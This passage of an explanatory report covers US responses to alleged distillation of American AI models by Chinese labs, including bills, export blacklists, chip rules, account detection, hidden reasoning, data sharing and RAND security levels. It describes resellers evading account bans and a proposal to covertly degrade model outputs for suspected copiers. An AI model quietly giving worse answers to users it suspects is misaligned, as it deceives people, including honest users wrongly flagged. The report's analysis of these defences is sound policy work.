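The bill would create a public list of attackers. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports two main objections to the bill. The first is that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The second is that it demands too little evidence, so the government could list a company based mainly on claims from its American competitors.

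Both objections are reasonable. 何 reports two remedies, which are to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. The first would also help American companies, since a law against breaking terms of service could cover much of their own web scraping.

A second bipartisan bill is less ambitious. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies defend themselves, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

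### Has Washington blacklisted the accused companies?

Exporters need a licence to send controlled American technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department has listed two of the accused groups in whole or in part, but for reasons other than the alleged copying.

| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Listed since January 2025 | Helping to modernise China's military |
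| Alibaba | Only its Singapore unit Apex, since 24 November 2026 | Risk of diverting AI chips |
| DeepSeek | A government panel approved a listing, but the administration held off | None published |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | No listing reported | None |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration was avoiding friction with Beijing. The US blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, along with six companies tied to the Singapore firm Megaspeed, which officials suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the decision (*US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, Stanciuc, 2026).

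Zhipu's case suggests that a listing does little to stop copying. The company had been on the list for more than a year when, according to the American security agencies, it copied GPT-5.5. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department did not treat a model's answers as a controlled item, so a listing might not bar an American company from answering Zhipu's requests. Just Security reports that listed Chinese companies have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

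Both recommend that the president use emergency economic powers to ban American companies from serving named copiers, and freeze the copiers' assets if they continue. This would reach more of the copying but carries more risk, because China could retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process.

The US government has moved faster on chips. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States has needed a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips would have enough memory to run about 50 copies of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, but would be far too few to train a frontier model quickly. The rule doesn't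 mention copied answers, but a company needs chips to train a model on those answers.

### Are the two governments talking about it?

The United States and China are talking about AI, but public accounts of the meetings don't mention distillation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use a new dialogue to share ways of testing models and warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

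After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they were due to meet again in mid-December. They could discuss copying in private, or may already have done so. But the administration's reluctance to blacklist DeepSeek suggests it is weighing copying against trade and other parts of its relationship with China.

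### How do AI companies defend their models?

**Detecting copiers.** Resellers can disguise everything a developer sees about an account except its requests, which must reach the model in readable form. They also plan for bans. CNAS found that one large reseller, CloseAI, listed a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses.

Catching more copiers usually means blocking more honest customers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so about eleven of every twelve flagged customers will be honest. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever copiers are rare. Looking for groups of accounts that send similar requests or share a payment method helps, because honest customers are less likely to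 form such groups.

**Hiding the chain of thought** keeps some of the most useful training material from copiers. It applies to every customer, so the company doesn't have to identify copiers first, but honest customers also can't see where the model's reasoning went wrong. It also doesn't protect the solutions a model writes out for users, which were enough to improve the small student model that Allouah and colleagues tested.

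Just Security reports that Anthropic is developing ways to make its models' outputs less useful for copying. A company could apply such changes only to suspected copiers. If the changes made answers worse, wrongly suspecting an honest user would do much more harm than closing their account by mistake. A programmer who loses an account can complain, but one who unknowingly receives worse code may put it into a product. A copier that checks its data carefully might notice the problem sooner. Hidden watermarks are safer for honest users, but they help prove copying rather than prevent it.

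**Sharing data.** Companies that each see only part of a campaign could find the rest by comparing records, but two areas of law make them cautious:

- Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2014 American regulators said that sharing technical information about cyber threats should not normally be a problem, and Congress added legal protection in 2015. CNAS says distillation doesn't fit neatly, because copiers misuse a service that is on sale and don't need malware or a break-in.
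- The Stored Communications Act limits what a provider can reveal about customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but how far this covers sharing across a whole industry is unsettled.

CNAS recommends official guidance on both points and a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from text. If two companies receive the same suspicious prompt, their hashes match, so they can spot it without showing each other what their customers wrote. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one word of the text changes, and copiers often send thousands of slight variations. The database would need codes that stay similar when the texts are similar, and these reveal a little more about what customers wrote.

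The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helps its members share information, but in June CNAS noted that Elon Musk's xAI didn't belong to it. CNAS wants the NSA to tell companies who is behind suspicious accounts, since a company's own records may show only a reseller.

### How can developers protect secrets and weights?

RAND has defined five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first RAND study applied them to weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic insights. The table lists the attackers and some protections for insights.

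| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Examples of protections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Software that watches important devices for intruders |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Formal limits on who knows what, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
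| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's help, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Some networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, limits on travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years on a state's top priority | Up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work on secrets, separate supply chains |

RAND says a system at level 4 can "likely" stop most attacks of that kind, but that a system at level 5, the highest, could only "plausibly" be claimed to do so.

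A company can choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. At level 2 and above, RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and never on laptops. Insights can't be confined this way because researchers remember them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their main principle for protecting insights, with the company dividing its knowledge so that each person and device holds only part of it. Suppose 100 people know a method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the rate Dean assumed for spies in his forecast. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only ten people know the method, it falls to about 10%. Compartments also limit what a single spy can take. Ding's job gave him access to secrets about Google's chips, software and network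 cards.

Dividing knowledge can slow research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. A team working on training data might repeat an experiment that had already failed for another team, or never learn that a colleague had solved its problem. Level 4 forbids AI programming assistants that run on outside computers, so a developer would have to run its own inside the secure network. Staff would have to report relationships, work remotely only from approved places and accept limits on foreign travel. At level 5, some might live on site.

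RAND doesn't estimate how much each security level would slow a company's research, but it says levels 1 and 2 would have little effect, level 3 would cause noticeable delays, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. Some measures at levels 4 and 5 might need government help, and secure buildings can take years to plan and build. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the money.

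If strict security slowed a company's research by 25% for two years, the company would lose six months of progress, which is about how far the best American models are ahead of Chinese ones. Level 5 security could therefore reduce a company's lead as much as the theft it was meant to prevent, although it would also keep dangerous models away from people who might misuse them.

### Has any of this worked?

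The best evidence so far that safeguards against distillation are slowing Chinese labs comes from anonymous sources in November 2026. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Someone familiar with Moonshot also said that safeguards had slowed its work, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

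If these accounts are right, the defences work to some extent, and at least two Chinese developers found copied answers useful enough to miss them. But neither source said how long the safeguards had delayed the work, and an employee of a late project may prefer to blame an outside obstacle. GLM-5.5 is also difficult to build. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in the meantime, in late November. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

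Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Such a switch is likely if some companies improve their defences before others, which is a practical reason for sharing data. Bans on individual accounts seem to have achieved less, since Just Security reports that resellers took only hours to replace the accounts Anthropic closed.

The November chip rule is too new to judge. One of the sources said it could delay Zhipu's launch into 2027. Moonshot, which trains its models on rented computers abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. It has been looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu is less exposed because it has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.
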